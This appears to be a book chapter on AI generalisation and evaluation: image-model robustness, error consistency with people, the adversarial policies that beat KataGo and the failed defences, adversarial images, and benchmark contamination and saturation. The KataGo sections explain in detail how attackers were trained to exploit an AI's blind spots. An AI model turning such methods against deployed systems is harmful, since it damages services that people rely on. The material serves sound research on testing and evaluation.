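Model A is the better choice for either kind of photograph. But model B is the better one to study for learning how to make networks cope with change, because it loses much less accuracy than other models that perform about as well.

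The measure can also be misleading, because a change that lowers both accuracies may still raise $\rho$. Taori and colleagues found this with networks trained on deliberately misleading images. These networks averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness on one test with video frames, but for one common design, this training lowered accuracy on the same test by an average of 8.5 points.

Across 204 models, most techniques for making networks robust did not help with natural changes in images, even when they helped with artificial noise or blur. The main exception was training on larger and more varied collections of images, though the best models gained only a percentage point or two on photographs from new sources. More data did not always help either. One network trained on 300 million images had slightly negative effective robustness, meaning that it did slightly worse on changed images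 than expected from its accuracy on the standard test.

### The same score with different mistakes

By 2021, networks trained on large datasets had caught up with people at recognising many distorted pictures. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, tested 90 people and 52 models on 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes and noisy photographs. The best models were more accurate than people on most of the sets. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a meaningless pattern that cut short further processing. These limits make the comparison fairer to networks that process an image in a single pass, but the results don't show whether the models would beat people who had longer to look.

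The models still made different mistakes. Raw agreement can hide this when accuracy is high. Two observers who each get 95 of 100 pictures right and never miss the same one agree on 90. Chance alone would give 90.5, so their error consistency is just below zero.

As in the tests of 2020, most models agreed with one another more than with people about which pictures were hard, even when their training methods differed greatly. Larger training sets brought models closer to people on only some kinds of picture.

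### When the training data is the web

Blur and noise were good tests for networks that had learnt only from clean photographs. A model trained on hundreds of millions of web images has learnt from many blurred and noisy ones too. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, easily found such images in LAION, a public collection of web images used to train many models. A high score on the old tests could therefore mean that models had become better at handling unfamiliar images, or that they had trained on images like those in the tests.

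Li and colleagues designed six distortions that are very unlikely to occur on the web. One rebuilds a picture as a mosaic of small, unrelated pictures with matching colours. Another breaks it into bent vertical lines, and a third covers it with overlapping shapes. Each comes in five strengths. Nineteen students had two and a half seconds to view each picture and then chose one of 16 categories, with a bonus for good performance.

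On three of the distortions, the best of 58 models did far better than the best student. On the other three, including the mosaics and the vertical lines, the two were about equal, although people did better when the lines were strongest. Because Li and colleagues picked the best model separately for each condition, the results do not show that any single model beat the best people throughout. But the large lead people had held only a few years earlier had clearly gone. Models had become more accurate, but their mistakes had not become more like people's. Error consistency between models and people ranged from 0 to 0.4, about the same as for older models.

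In a further experiment in the same study, Li and colleagues trained one network on about 336,000 images with the six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics. A company that included similar pictures in its training data, by accident or on purpose, would get a similar benefit. Outsiders would see only the high score, so they can no longer be sure that such a score reflects generalisation.

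Anyone can search LAION, but while a search can prove that it contains blurred pictures, it can hardly prove that it contains nothing like a given distortion. Li and colleagues therefore argue only that their images are further from LAION than the older tests are. Outsiders can't make even that comparison with a company's private collection. Barbu and colleagues put a one-pixel red border around every ObjectNet picture so that anyone could search for leaked copies, but this also works only if the collection is searchable. Publication adds to the problem, since pictures of the new distortions are now on the web.

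Language has the same difficulty. Nobody can repeat the "jump" experiment on a finished chat model, because its training data already includes descriptions of people jumping twice, backwards and around corners. Invented words such as "dax" only partly solve the problem, because rules like "repeat it three times" are still familiar to the model.

### The words a child hears and a model reads

Even a test that is equally new to a person and a model does not measure how much experience each needed beforehand. Margondai and colleagues put a child's exposure to language at fewer than 100 million words by the age of thirteen, or at most about 21,000 a day. At that rate, a child would need 13,000 to 130,000 years to hear as many words as a language model is trained on.

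The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, tests what models can learn from no more words than a child hears. Summarising the results, Margondai and colleagues write that even systems built for the purpose rarely match models trained on far more data. But the organisers reported that the winning design of 2023 beat models trained on trillions of words when both were scored on the competition's own tests, which focus on grammar and basic understanding. So models seem able to learn much of grammar from as many words as a child hears, but that amount has not been enough to produce a broadly capable model.

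Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in a November 2025 interview that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He regarded this as a fundamental problem.

Comparing a model's whole training with only a person's own lifetime is uneven, as is often pointed out, because evolution has shaped the human brain over hundreds of millions of years. But the human genome has about three billion letters, which is less than a gigabyte of information and far less than the text used to train a large model. Whatever people inherit must therefore be mostly a good way of learning and some basic expectations about the world, rather than a store of facts.

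Sutskever accepted that evolution could explain why people learn to see and move so quickly. He thought it a poor explanation for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for people to have evolved a talent for them. The argument is good but not conclusive, because older abilities such as planning and language may also help with programming.

The network in the *Nature* study illustrates on a small scale how long preparation can make later learning fast. After practising on 100,000 languages, it could learn another from 14 examples. But it failed just outside the range of its practice, while people cope with subjects that their ancestors never encountered. If evolution prepared people in a similar way, it did so far more flexibly.

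Results from 2026 make Sutskever's claim look too broad, at least for models that have already been trained. With its developer's memory features, GPT-6 Astra learnt the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer moves than a typical successful player. This shows that a model with enormous prior training, as Astra had, can sometimes learn something new from very few observations, but not that a model can become capable in the first place on as little experience as a person.

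A more direct test would apply the design of the "jump" experiment to a large model. A company could remove everything about programming from the training data, then give the finished model a beginner's textbook and compare its progress with that of students who had never programmed. Filtering the data would be difficult and training the model would be very expensive, but the company would know what the training data left out.

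## Searching for positions that defeat a superhuman Go program

A fixed set of questions reveals only the failures those questions cover. In adversarial search, the tester looks for failures by using the result of each attempt to choose the next. One well-documented case involves KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. In 2022, researchers trained a second program that beat KataGo in more than 97% of games, although ordinary amateurs can beat the second program.

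### Groups, capture and life

Black and White take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a *group*. A player captures an opposing group, removing it from the board, by filling the last empty point it touches. A group with two separate holes inside it is safe, because the opponent can't fill both at once. Such a group is *alive*, and a group that can no longer avoid capture is *dead*. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

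In this invented position, the outer black stones are safe.

```
. B B B B B B B .
B W W W W W W W B
B W B B B B . W B
B W W W W W W W B
. B B B B B B B .
```

White has a ring around four black stones, and Black has surrounded the ring. The ring touches only one empty point, the gap in the middle row. If it is White's turn, White should obviously play there, which captures the four black stones and leaves enough room for two holes, so the ring lives. Otherwise, Black can play there and capture all 16 white stones. KataGo loses to larger and slower versions of this trap, in which it has many chances to save its ring but plays elsewhere.

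### Training the attacker

KataGo learnt mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search looks ahead through possible continuations. The more positions it examines per move, the better it plays. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that the version they attacked played like a weak professional without search, and better than any human when it examined more than about 128 positions per move.

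The attacker started with a random network and played about a million games against frozen copies of KataGo, which had trained on about 57 million games. It learnt only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not to imitate it. While planning, the attacker could check how KataGo's network would respond to any position, but it could not see the network's weights. An untrained attacker would have lost every game against the full program, so training began with early, weak versions. Whenever the attacker won often enough, it moved on to a stronger version or one that searched further.

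The first successful attack exploited the end of the game, which comes when both players pass. Under the computer rules in use, KataGo got no points for an area that still contained stray enemy stones. The attacker left such stones in KataGo's areas, and KataGo passed before removing them. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the same attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. A new attacker trained against the corrected program discovered the ring.

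The new attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

The attacker is nevertheless bad at Go. It played more than 2,300 games against the public on the KGS Go server and was ranked at about 17 kyu, a novice's level. One of the researchers, also a novice, beat it. An amateur can therefore beat the attacker, even though the attacker beats KataGo and KataGo beats the amateur. The attacker's weakness matters because a win by a stronger all-round player would show only that KataGo was not perfect.

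### What KataGo gets wrong

In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the end, and often changed that estimate just one move before losing the ring. David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that its network passes information about empty points from stone to stone, and that in a ring it counts the same points repeatedly. KataGo would then judge the ring to have much more room than it does.

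In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether the ring itself was the problem by changing a single stone to break it. They used a newer program of their own. Black was winning whether or not the ring was complete. After searching 512 positions, the program estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9% with the ring complete and 1.7% with it broken. Searching 2,048 positions lowered the first estimate to 6.5%. But when Wang and colleagues had KataGo search a billion positions in each of five situations from games it had lost, it still chose a losing move every time.

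The attacker also sometimes beat programs it had never trained against, winning 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat either program.

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then used the same plan without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on KGS. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. With that head start, a professional would hardly ever lose to anyone. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they examined 100,000 positions per move, and other people have since used the plan against several more programs. These programs therefore misjudge a whole type of position, not just one exact sequence of moves, and a person can recognise that type and set it up on purpose.

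### Average case and worst case

KataGo's results depend on whether one asks about its usual opponents or its most dangerous one. Let $w(o)$ be its win rate against an opponent $o$, and let $p(o)$ be the share of its games that it plays against that opponent. Then

$$\text{average case}=\sum_o p(o)\,w(o),\qquad \text{worst case}=\min_{o\in A} w(o),$$

where $A$ is the set of opponents that somebody could produce with a given amount of computing. The limit is necessary because a perfect player could presumably beat any existing program.

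Suppose, for illustration, that one ordinary game in a million is decided by a ring and that KataGo loses all of these games. Its average win rate would fall by only 0.0001 percentage points, and a random sample of 10,000 games would have a 99% chance of containing no such game. This may be why, as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness in the three years that enthusiasts and professionals had been using KataGo. But an opponent who can create a ring in almost every game can still exploit it.

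The search shows that KataGo's worst-case win rate was 2.7% or lower. A failed search would not have proved KataGo safe, because a different search might have succeeded. The result doesn't show how often KataGo makes such mistakes in ordinary games, just as questions chosen because models fail them don't show how often models fail in general. Someone who uses KataGo to review their own games mostly needs good average play, but the organiser of a contest with prize money also has to worry about the worst case.

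### Three attempts at a defence

From December 2022, Wu started a small share of KataGo's training games, at first 0.08%, from positions with rings. Against the KataGo of May 2023, the original attacker won none of 400 games when KataGo examined 1,600 positions per move. But after further training against the updated program, the attacker won 47% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two other defences.

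Their second defence was nine rounds of alternating training. In each round, KataGo trained until it could beat the latest attacker, and the attacker then trained against the improved KataGo. About 18% of KataGo's training games in these rounds were against the attacker.

The third was a new network design. KataGo uses a *convolutional* network, which combines information from neighbouring points step by step. A commenter on *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes*, a post about the attack, suspected that this design caused the weakness. If so, training against particular rings would only move the weakness around. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a program with a *vision transformer*, a design that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program won two of three games against professionals.

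The table shows how often attackers beat each program, by the number of positions the program examined per move.

| Program | Attack | 512 | 4,096 | 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo before any defence | ring | – | 97% | – |
| With ring positions in training, December 2023 | gift | 91% | – | – |
| With ring positions in training, May 2024 | ring | – | 75% | 56% |
| After nine rounds | ring, by the ninth attacker | – | 59% | 42% |
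| After nine rounds | ring, by a separately trained attacker | 81% | 4% | – |
| Vision transformer | ring | – | – | 78% |

The defences usually stopped the attacks that the program had trained against, and some new attacks failed once it searched further. But none of the programs was safe from a newly trained attacker. The vision transformer lost too, so convolution can't be the whole cause. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play training, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never learn to exploit a mistake that both make.

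The "gift" in the table is a different trap. *Beyond the Board* (2024) explains that KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, as if it could then take one back. The rules forbid that recapture because it would repeat an earlier board position. The attacker uses the extra move to rescue a group that had seemed dead. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives a signal marking the forbidden moves.

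These programs date from 2023 and 2024, so the results don't show how the current KataGo would do. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as the defensive training in the nine rounds, which was one obstacle to a better defence. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for situations in which a system fails. It doesn't require training an attacker. Searches like this that use less computing could supply a wider range of attacks to train against.

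### Would people have such weaknesses too?

Tseng and colleagues conclude that the best Go programs lack a concept that amateurs easily learn. Their test is whether a person of ordinary skill, taking over at the critical moment without knowing what comes next, would reliably do better than the program. In these games, an amateur would avoid the traps virtually every time, by capturing the stones inside the ring or not offering the gift.

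One could object that the contest was unfair to KataGo. The attackers practised against a program that could not change, whereas nobody can play a million games against a person who learns nothing from them. A professional who lost a ring of stones would review the game and be unlikely to lose the same way again.

The point about learning from a loss does not explain much of KataGo's failure, because the defences gave it many chances to learn. It still lost to new rings that differed mainly in their size, position and the stones inside them. People find these variations subtle and about equally easy to defend against. This seems to me the best evidence that KataGo generalises differently from people, since it learnt something narrower than the general idea despite having plenty of examples. A program that kept learning while it played might do better, and Tseng and colleagues suggest trying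 this.

The point about KataGo being frozen during the search is stronger. Amateurs can avoid these traps, but the attackers designed them to beat KataGo. A search aimed at a particular person might find quite different traps that work on that person.

Research on images provides some evidence about this. Small, calculated changes to a photograph can make a network mislabel it, such as calling a panda a gibbon. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether such changes also mislead people. They could not calculate changes from a human brain, so they looked for ones that fooled ten networks at once, each with an added layer that imitated the blur at the edges of human vision. They then showed 38 people the pictures for about a fifteenth of a second each.

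People made more mistakes on the altered pictures than on the originals. As a check, the researchers also added each pattern of changes upside down, which should spoil the picture about as much without pushing it towards a particular label. In the cat and dog test, 22 of 35 people did worse with the original pattern than with the inverted one. In another test, neither answer was correct. For example, people might see an aeroplane altered to make a network label it a dog, and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the answer favoured by the change more often than they would have by chance.

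It is less clear how much people and networks have in common here. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone asked people to choose from a network's labels and found that their choices reliably agreed with the network's on many kinds of misleading picture. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that the agreement was weak and varied greatly from person to person and image to image. It dropped almost to chance when the experimenters controlled for factors such as the choice of pictures and the labels offered.

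People given unlimited time generally still recognised what was in the altered pictures that Elsayed and colleagues used. Looking for longer may make people harder to fool, perhaps because the brain can process the picture repeatedly. Or people may be just as easy to fool, but by changes that a search on networks does not find. Elsayed and colleagues could not tell which, because they had no way to search a person's visual system directly, the way Wang and colleagues searched KataGo.

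## Leaked questions and training aimed at the test

Adversarial search looks for a system's worst results, but ordinary tests can make a system look better than it is. This happens when something raises its score on the test more than it improves its performance on other tasks. Suppose a test consists of a hundred puzzles like the club words, each with its own rule. A model may have trained on the test's questions and memorised that BEE and ZOO are members. It may have learned the test's format, for instance that the rules always concern spelling and never meaning. Or it may have trained on a million similar puzzles with different words and rules.

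A private test set prevents only the leaking of questions. Testers usually publish some examples, which reveal the format, and anyone can then write more puzzles of the same kind and train a system on them.

### Searching the training data

The most direct way to find leaked questions is to search the training data for matching text. A program splits each test question into overlapping runs of several words and flags the question if any run appears in the training data. *SRPO* (2026), a paper on training reasoning models, checked seven tests this way, using runs of eight words or word fragments. The search flagged 3 of the 500 questions in MATH-500, a mathematics test, and all three were false alarms caused by stock phrases such as "find the value of x such that". Longer runs produce fewer false alarms but miss more copies with a changed word.

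The method also misses questions that have been completely reworded. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched published training data from the Olmo 3 model for examples that pose the same problem as a test question in different words. They found at least one for every question in MBPP, a test of short programming exercises. None of the standard filters they tried removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

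Many of the duplicates were probably written independently of the test. One MBPP exercise is to write a program that flattens a nested list. Programmers write such programs all the time, so the exercise would have been in the training data even if the test had been kept private.

Test designers can make leaks easier to find by adding a *canary string*, a long random code that occurs nowhere else, to every file of the test. Developers can then discard any document that contains the code. If a model can complete the code from its first few characters, it has almost certainly trained on such a document. The red border around the ObjectNet pictures works in a similar way. But markers depend on developers' cooperation, and they don't help when someone copies a question into a forum post without the code.

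### Looking for traces in the model

Outsiders can test a model for signs of a leak without access to its training data. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) uses the order in which a public test lists its questions. That order is usually arbitrary, so a model that has never seen the file should not systematically give it a higher probability than other orders. The tester joins the questions in the published order, uses the model to calculate the probability of the resulting text, and repeats this for shuffled orders. With 99 shuffles, the published order would have the highest probability by chance only one time in a hundred.

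In a more sensitive version, the tester cuts the file into pieces and calculates for each piece

$$s=\log p(\text{published order})-\text{average of }\log p(\text{shuffled orders}).$$

If the file was not in the model's training data, the values of $s$ should average about zero. Oren and colleagues added ten test sets to a model's training data. The method detected every set that appeared at least ten times, and sometimes one that appeared only twice. It found little evidence of widespread leaks in four public models of the time. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) later applied it to small open models and found signs of several multilingual tests in three of them.

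This method lets the tester set the rate of false alarms in advance. But it requires the model's probabilities, which companies often withhold, and it can miss questions that leaked one at a time or in a different order.

A simpler check compares a model's scores on questions from before and after the date its training data ends. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) did this with AIME, an American mathematics competition, and a model whose data ended in July 2024. The model solved 58.5% of the problems from 1983 to 2024, but 36.7% of the 30 problems from 2025.

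The model failed to finish its reasoning on more of the 2025 problems than the older ones, and it solved every 2025 problem that it finished. The 22-point drop may therefore be due to harder problems rather than memory, although memory could also have helped the model to finish some of the older ones. The model sometimes answered older problems correctly without finishing its reasoning. That may well be due to memory, but such cases account for only about 2.5 of the 22 points.

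A model's stated cut-off date can be misleading. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) tested a Gemini model on the International Physics Olympiad of July 2025. The model's stated cut-off was January 2025, but Google released it in February 2026. Companies often build several models from one expensive first stage of training, then train each further, so newer questions could have entered the training data at the later stage.

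### A fresh copy of a well-known test

The most informative check is to write a new test as similar as possible to the old one. Zhang, Da and colleagues did this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) for GSM8K, the set of school word problems that GSM-Symbolic also used. Scale AI paid people about $180,000 to write and check the new questions without help from language models. The new test, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems that match the originals in number of steps and size of answers.

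The team also used people to test whether the new problems matched the old ones. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, hardly better than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new ones were, if anything, slightly easier.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Change in points |
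|---|---|---|---|
| Yi 6B Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | −8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | 82.6% | 75.4% | −7.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | −6.2 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | −0.2 |
| GPT-4 | 91.1% | 92.3% | +1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | +2.2 |

The largest drop was 8 points, and the changes for the three leading models in the table could be due to chance. Even the models whose scores fell most could still solve most of the kinds of problem they had solved before, so they had not merely memorised answers.

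The leading models' results do not show that GSM8K was absent from their training data, because a model that can solve a question anyway gains nothing from having seen it. Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that these models saw the test but could have solved its questions anyway. Mistral Large was the only model in its family whose score did not drop, and the company is unlikely to have kept the test out of the training data for that model only.

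Leaked questions also do not explain all the drops. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to lose more on GSM1k, as one would expect if they had been trained on it. But Math-Shepherd lost 7 points although it assigned the text a relatively low probability. Its developers may have trained it on similar material, or chosen the version that scored best on GSM8K. The Llemma models lost almost nothing, although their published training data contained a few GSM8K questions.

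Later audits support the suspicion that questions leaked into small models' training data, but don't settle how much the leaks helped. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested whether models predict a question less well after reading others from the same set. Such examples normally improve prediction, but they can worsen it when a model has memorised the text. In four small open models, prediction worsened for between 21% and 78% of GSM8K questions, but for none of the questions in a version that redefined the arithmetic operations. The comparison is less conclusive because examples are especially useful when the operations are new.

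*Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) changed only the numbers in GSM8K questions. On the changed questions, the rate of reasoning errors rose by about 6 percentage points for Gemma 2 2B and about 1 point for GPT-4o. It fell slightly for Phi-3 mini, although that model had scored 4 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Phi-3 mini may have remembered methods rather than answers, since a remembered method still works when the numbers change. *Excess Separability* (2026) suggests that lower scores on GSM1k might also come from an overlooked difference between the two sets of questions, or from models having adapted to the style of GSM8K.

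### Colour codes and remembered repairs

At least one model had clearly learned the format of ARC's grid puzzles. People see the cells as colours, but language models receive them as numbers from 0 to 9. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the instructions mentioned neither ARC nor colours, but the model's reasoning included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which match ARC's colour code. Chollet and colleagues conclude that ARC data was well represented in the model's training. They could not tell how much this had raised its score.

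The public puzzles use the same colour code as the private ones, so knowing the code is not evidence that private puzzles leaked. Knowing that 3 means green is little help by itself, but it suggests practice on similar public puzzles, which worries the foundation.

Models had seen the actual answers to SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming tasks based on real bug reports from 12 open-source projects. A model receives the report and the old code, and hidden tests check its repair. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop reporting scores on the test, and urged other developers to do the same.

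OpenAI had engineers examine 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. Some hidden tests, for example, required a function name that the bug report never mentioned. Such flaws helped to reveal the leak, since a model is unlikely to produce the right name unless it was trained on the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, its reasoning referred to a detail that was missing from the task but appeared in the release notes of a later version of the software.

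OpenAI then gave GPT-5 the answers and had it question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task, while another model checked that GPT-5 was not giving too much away. For some tasks, each of the three reproduced the original repair or exact details of the wording. This shows that they had seen part of the test, but OpenAI did not say how many tasks were affected, so nobody can correct the scores. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the test "Flawed".

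OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the leading scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken too, and withdrew its recommendation. Some of these tasks rejected correct repairs and others accepted incomplete ones, so the errors could have lowered or raised scores.

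### From 100% to 39%

In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra's training data might have described those flaws, so OpenAI built a second version of the test from flaws from the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on it. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 78.5% to 5.5%, or to 11.5% when it hit fewer of the test's limits.

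noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary by an IT company, takes Astra's fall as a measure of how much of the perfect score belonged to the test and not to the model. But harder questions would have the same effect. The new version has only 20 items, and OpenAI warns that some may be impossible under the test's conditions. The designers of GSM1k timed people on both versions of their test, and a similar trial with security experts would show whether the newer flaws are harder.

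The rebuilt test is better evidence of how the two models differ. Astra led Sol by 21.5 points on the old flaws and by at least 27.5 on the new ones, so familiarity with the old flaws can't explain Astra's lead.

### Claude Opus 5 on two sets of games

Training on similar questions is harder to detect than a leak because it leaves no copied text. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) attributed Opus 5's jump on ARC-AGI-3 in July to strong logical reasoning. The Decoder noted that Anthropic had developed the model after the format of the games became public. The company could therefore have trained it on similar games, though there is no proof that it did.

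*Witness* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with 17 private test games, provides a comparison. The player draws a path across a grid from a start to a goal, and has to discover the hidden rules that make a path valid. It is scored much like ARC-AGI-3, and the main score covers the first five of each game's 20 levels. Each model played every game five times, so it had 1,700 chances to solve a level.

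| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 1.5 | 30.2 |
| Witness, main score | 22.8 | 30.6 |
| Witness, score over all 20 levels | 1.8 | 9.4 |
| Witness, levels solved out of 1,700 | 203 | 405 |
| Witness, main score with the raw grid only | 11.0 | 30.3 |

Early results in July already showed a smaller gain for Opus 5 on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. Guanghan Ning, who leads the project, said the pattern was consistent with training on the genre. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that the one bad result could be isolated, since Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. According to The Decoder, Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved more broadly on Witness, though by much less than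 on ARC-AGI-3.

The later figures in the table suggest another explanation. Witness normally describes the board to the model in text, whereas ARC-AGI-3 gives only a raw grid of cells. When Ning and colleagues removed the description, Opus 4.8's score fell by half and Opus 5's hardly changed, so the gap between them grew from 8 points to 19. Much of the jump on ARC-AGI-3 may therefore have come from reading the grid better, which helps less on Witness.

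Opus 5's improvement over its predecessor also depends on which score is used. Its main score was only a third higher, but it solved twice as many levels. Differences in the harness could also contribute, since OpenAI had tripled Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 by changing two memory settings.

None of this rules out practice on the genre, because a model could learn to read raw grids from games like those in ARC-AGI-3. Witness does show that Opus 5 still had trouble discovering rules. On a separate set of public games, its score rose from 59.9 to 97.8 when it was told the rules. Later progress on ARC-AGI-3 also did not fully carry over to Witness. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness, about twice Opus 5's score, but its main score on Witness was 27.6, slightly below Opus 5's.

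### What the remedies cost

A private test set works only while its questions stay secret. In Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, Lukas Donkers of ARC Prize warns that after a leak, companies could train their models on the private games. Yet testers have to send their questions to a company's servers to test its models. Zhang and colleagues therefore held back a few extra questions that no company had received, which would help reveal a leak.

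Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding bad questions or repeating the test. As a compromise, the GSM1k team promised to publish the whole set by June 2025. Publishing the set lets others check it, but it can then no longer be used as a secret test.

Regularly renewed questions can be newer than the training data, but editions may differ in difficulty, as the AIME and ExploitBench results illustrate. Testers can make editions more comparable by giving the new one to older models too, as OpenAI did with Sol. Writing new questions by hand is also expensive. GSM1k cost about $150 per question, including checks, though it contains only school arithmetic.

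Generated tasks are easier to renew. For Witness, a language model writes two separate programs for each proposed rule, and the rule is rejected if the programs still give different answers about which paths are valid. Other programs discard levels that random play could solve or that have too many solutions. These checks removed 97% of the proposed levels. But all the games involve drawing a path on a grid. If the designers publish the generator, outsiders can examine the test properly, but developers also get an unlimited supply of practice games.

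Testing a model on a second test from the same field can show how far practice on the first carries over. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on rewritten questions from half of MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories such as murder mysteries. Its score on the other half rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%. Its score on another detective test did not rise, but the model was close to guessing there, so this is weak evidence that the gain was narrow. The gain did carry over in programming, where training on rewritten MBPP questions raised the score on a different programming test from 55.3% to 67.0%.

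### Practice as ordinary learning

People also practise for tests by working through old exam papers, and we regard a driver's skill as real even though it came from lessons. Spiesberger and colleagues accept that developers may reasonably try to cover all common tasks in training.

Ning and colleagues found some support for this view when they trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, on 22 public games. After training, the model solved 122 of the 1,700 levels in the private games, which had different rules, up from 67 before. It also gained an average of 4.1 points on four other tests of working out rules and testing hypotheses, including one that involved deciphering codes. The gains were modest, and a smaller model did not improve at all, but the larger model had learned something from the games that was useful outside them.

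Whether practice distorts a score depends on what the score is supposed to measure. If an employer wants to know whether a model can do a particular job, training it on that job doesn't distort the score. But if a test compares how quickly models and people learn an unfamiliar game, practice on similar games can distort the scores of both. ARC Prize excluded people who might have practised its games from the human baseline, but it can't do the same for models without knowing what their developers trained them on.

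## How quickly tests reach full marks, and what follows

A test can lose its value without any leak when the best systems all score too close together. In September 2026, OpenAI published results for six models on GPQA Diamond, a selected part of the GPQA science questions. GPT-6 Astra came first with 96.0% and Claude Fable 5 last with 92.6%. The 3.4-point gap could come from a difference in ability, luck or mistakes in the answer key.

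### Luck and wrong answer keys

If a model has a probability $p$ of answering each of $n$ questions correctly, then about 95% of the time its score will be within

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

of $p$. At 95% on 100 questions, this margin is 4.3 points either way. Narrowing it to one point would take about 1,800 questions.

Giving two models the same questions makes the comparison fairer, since neither can get an easier set. But suppose one model gets 95 out of 100 right and the other gets 97, and the second model's three mistakes are among the first one's five. The models then differ on only two questions. If they were equally good, the same model would get both of those right half the time by chance, so this is hardly evidence that the second model is better.

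When a test's answer key contains errors, a solver who is always right scores below 100%. If the key is wrong on 6 of 100 questions, that solver scores 94%. A model that scores 97% must have given at least three of the key's wrong answers, perhaps because it made the same mistakes as the people who wrote the questions, or because it had seen the key. Above 94%, a higher score is not a sign of greater knowledge.

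Errors on this scale are common. The audit of MMLU mentioned in the first section found wrong answers to 6.5% of its questions, and OpenAI found serious flaws in about 16% of SWE-bench Verified and 30% of SWE-Bench Pro. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found documented problems with 40 of 60 text benchmarks, including wrong answers, ambiguous questions and overlap with training data. Those 40 were 51.5 months old on average and the other 20 were 30.9, possibly because people had had longer to look for faults in the older ones.

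### How many tests are saturated

Akhtar and colleagues also measured how many of the 60 benchmarks still separate the leading models. Let $s_1$ and $s_5$ be the best and fifth-best scores on a test, and let $SE$ be the standard error of the difference between them, which is roughly how much it would vary by luck. Their index is

$$S=\exp\left[-\left(\frac{s_1-s_5}{SE}\right)^2\right].$$

The measure is close to 1 when the five best models are too close to tell apart. The calculation of $SE$ treats each test as if it had only the square root of its real number of questions, which is meant to stop a few very large tests from dominating the results.

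GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, which count as 14 in calculating the saturation index. The top five scores in OpenAI's table range from 93.7% to 96.0%, so the index is about 0.93. Akhtar and colleagues classify 0.7 or above as high saturation, and 29 of the 60 tests reached that level.

If all 198 questions counted, the index for GPQA Diamond would be only 0.34. When Akhtar and colleagues made the same change to their own data, the ranking of the tests hardly changed, but about four in five tests moved to another of the five categories. Their finding that nearly half of the tests are saturated is therefore less reliable than their ranking. The index can also be high when the leading models have similarly low scores, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation.

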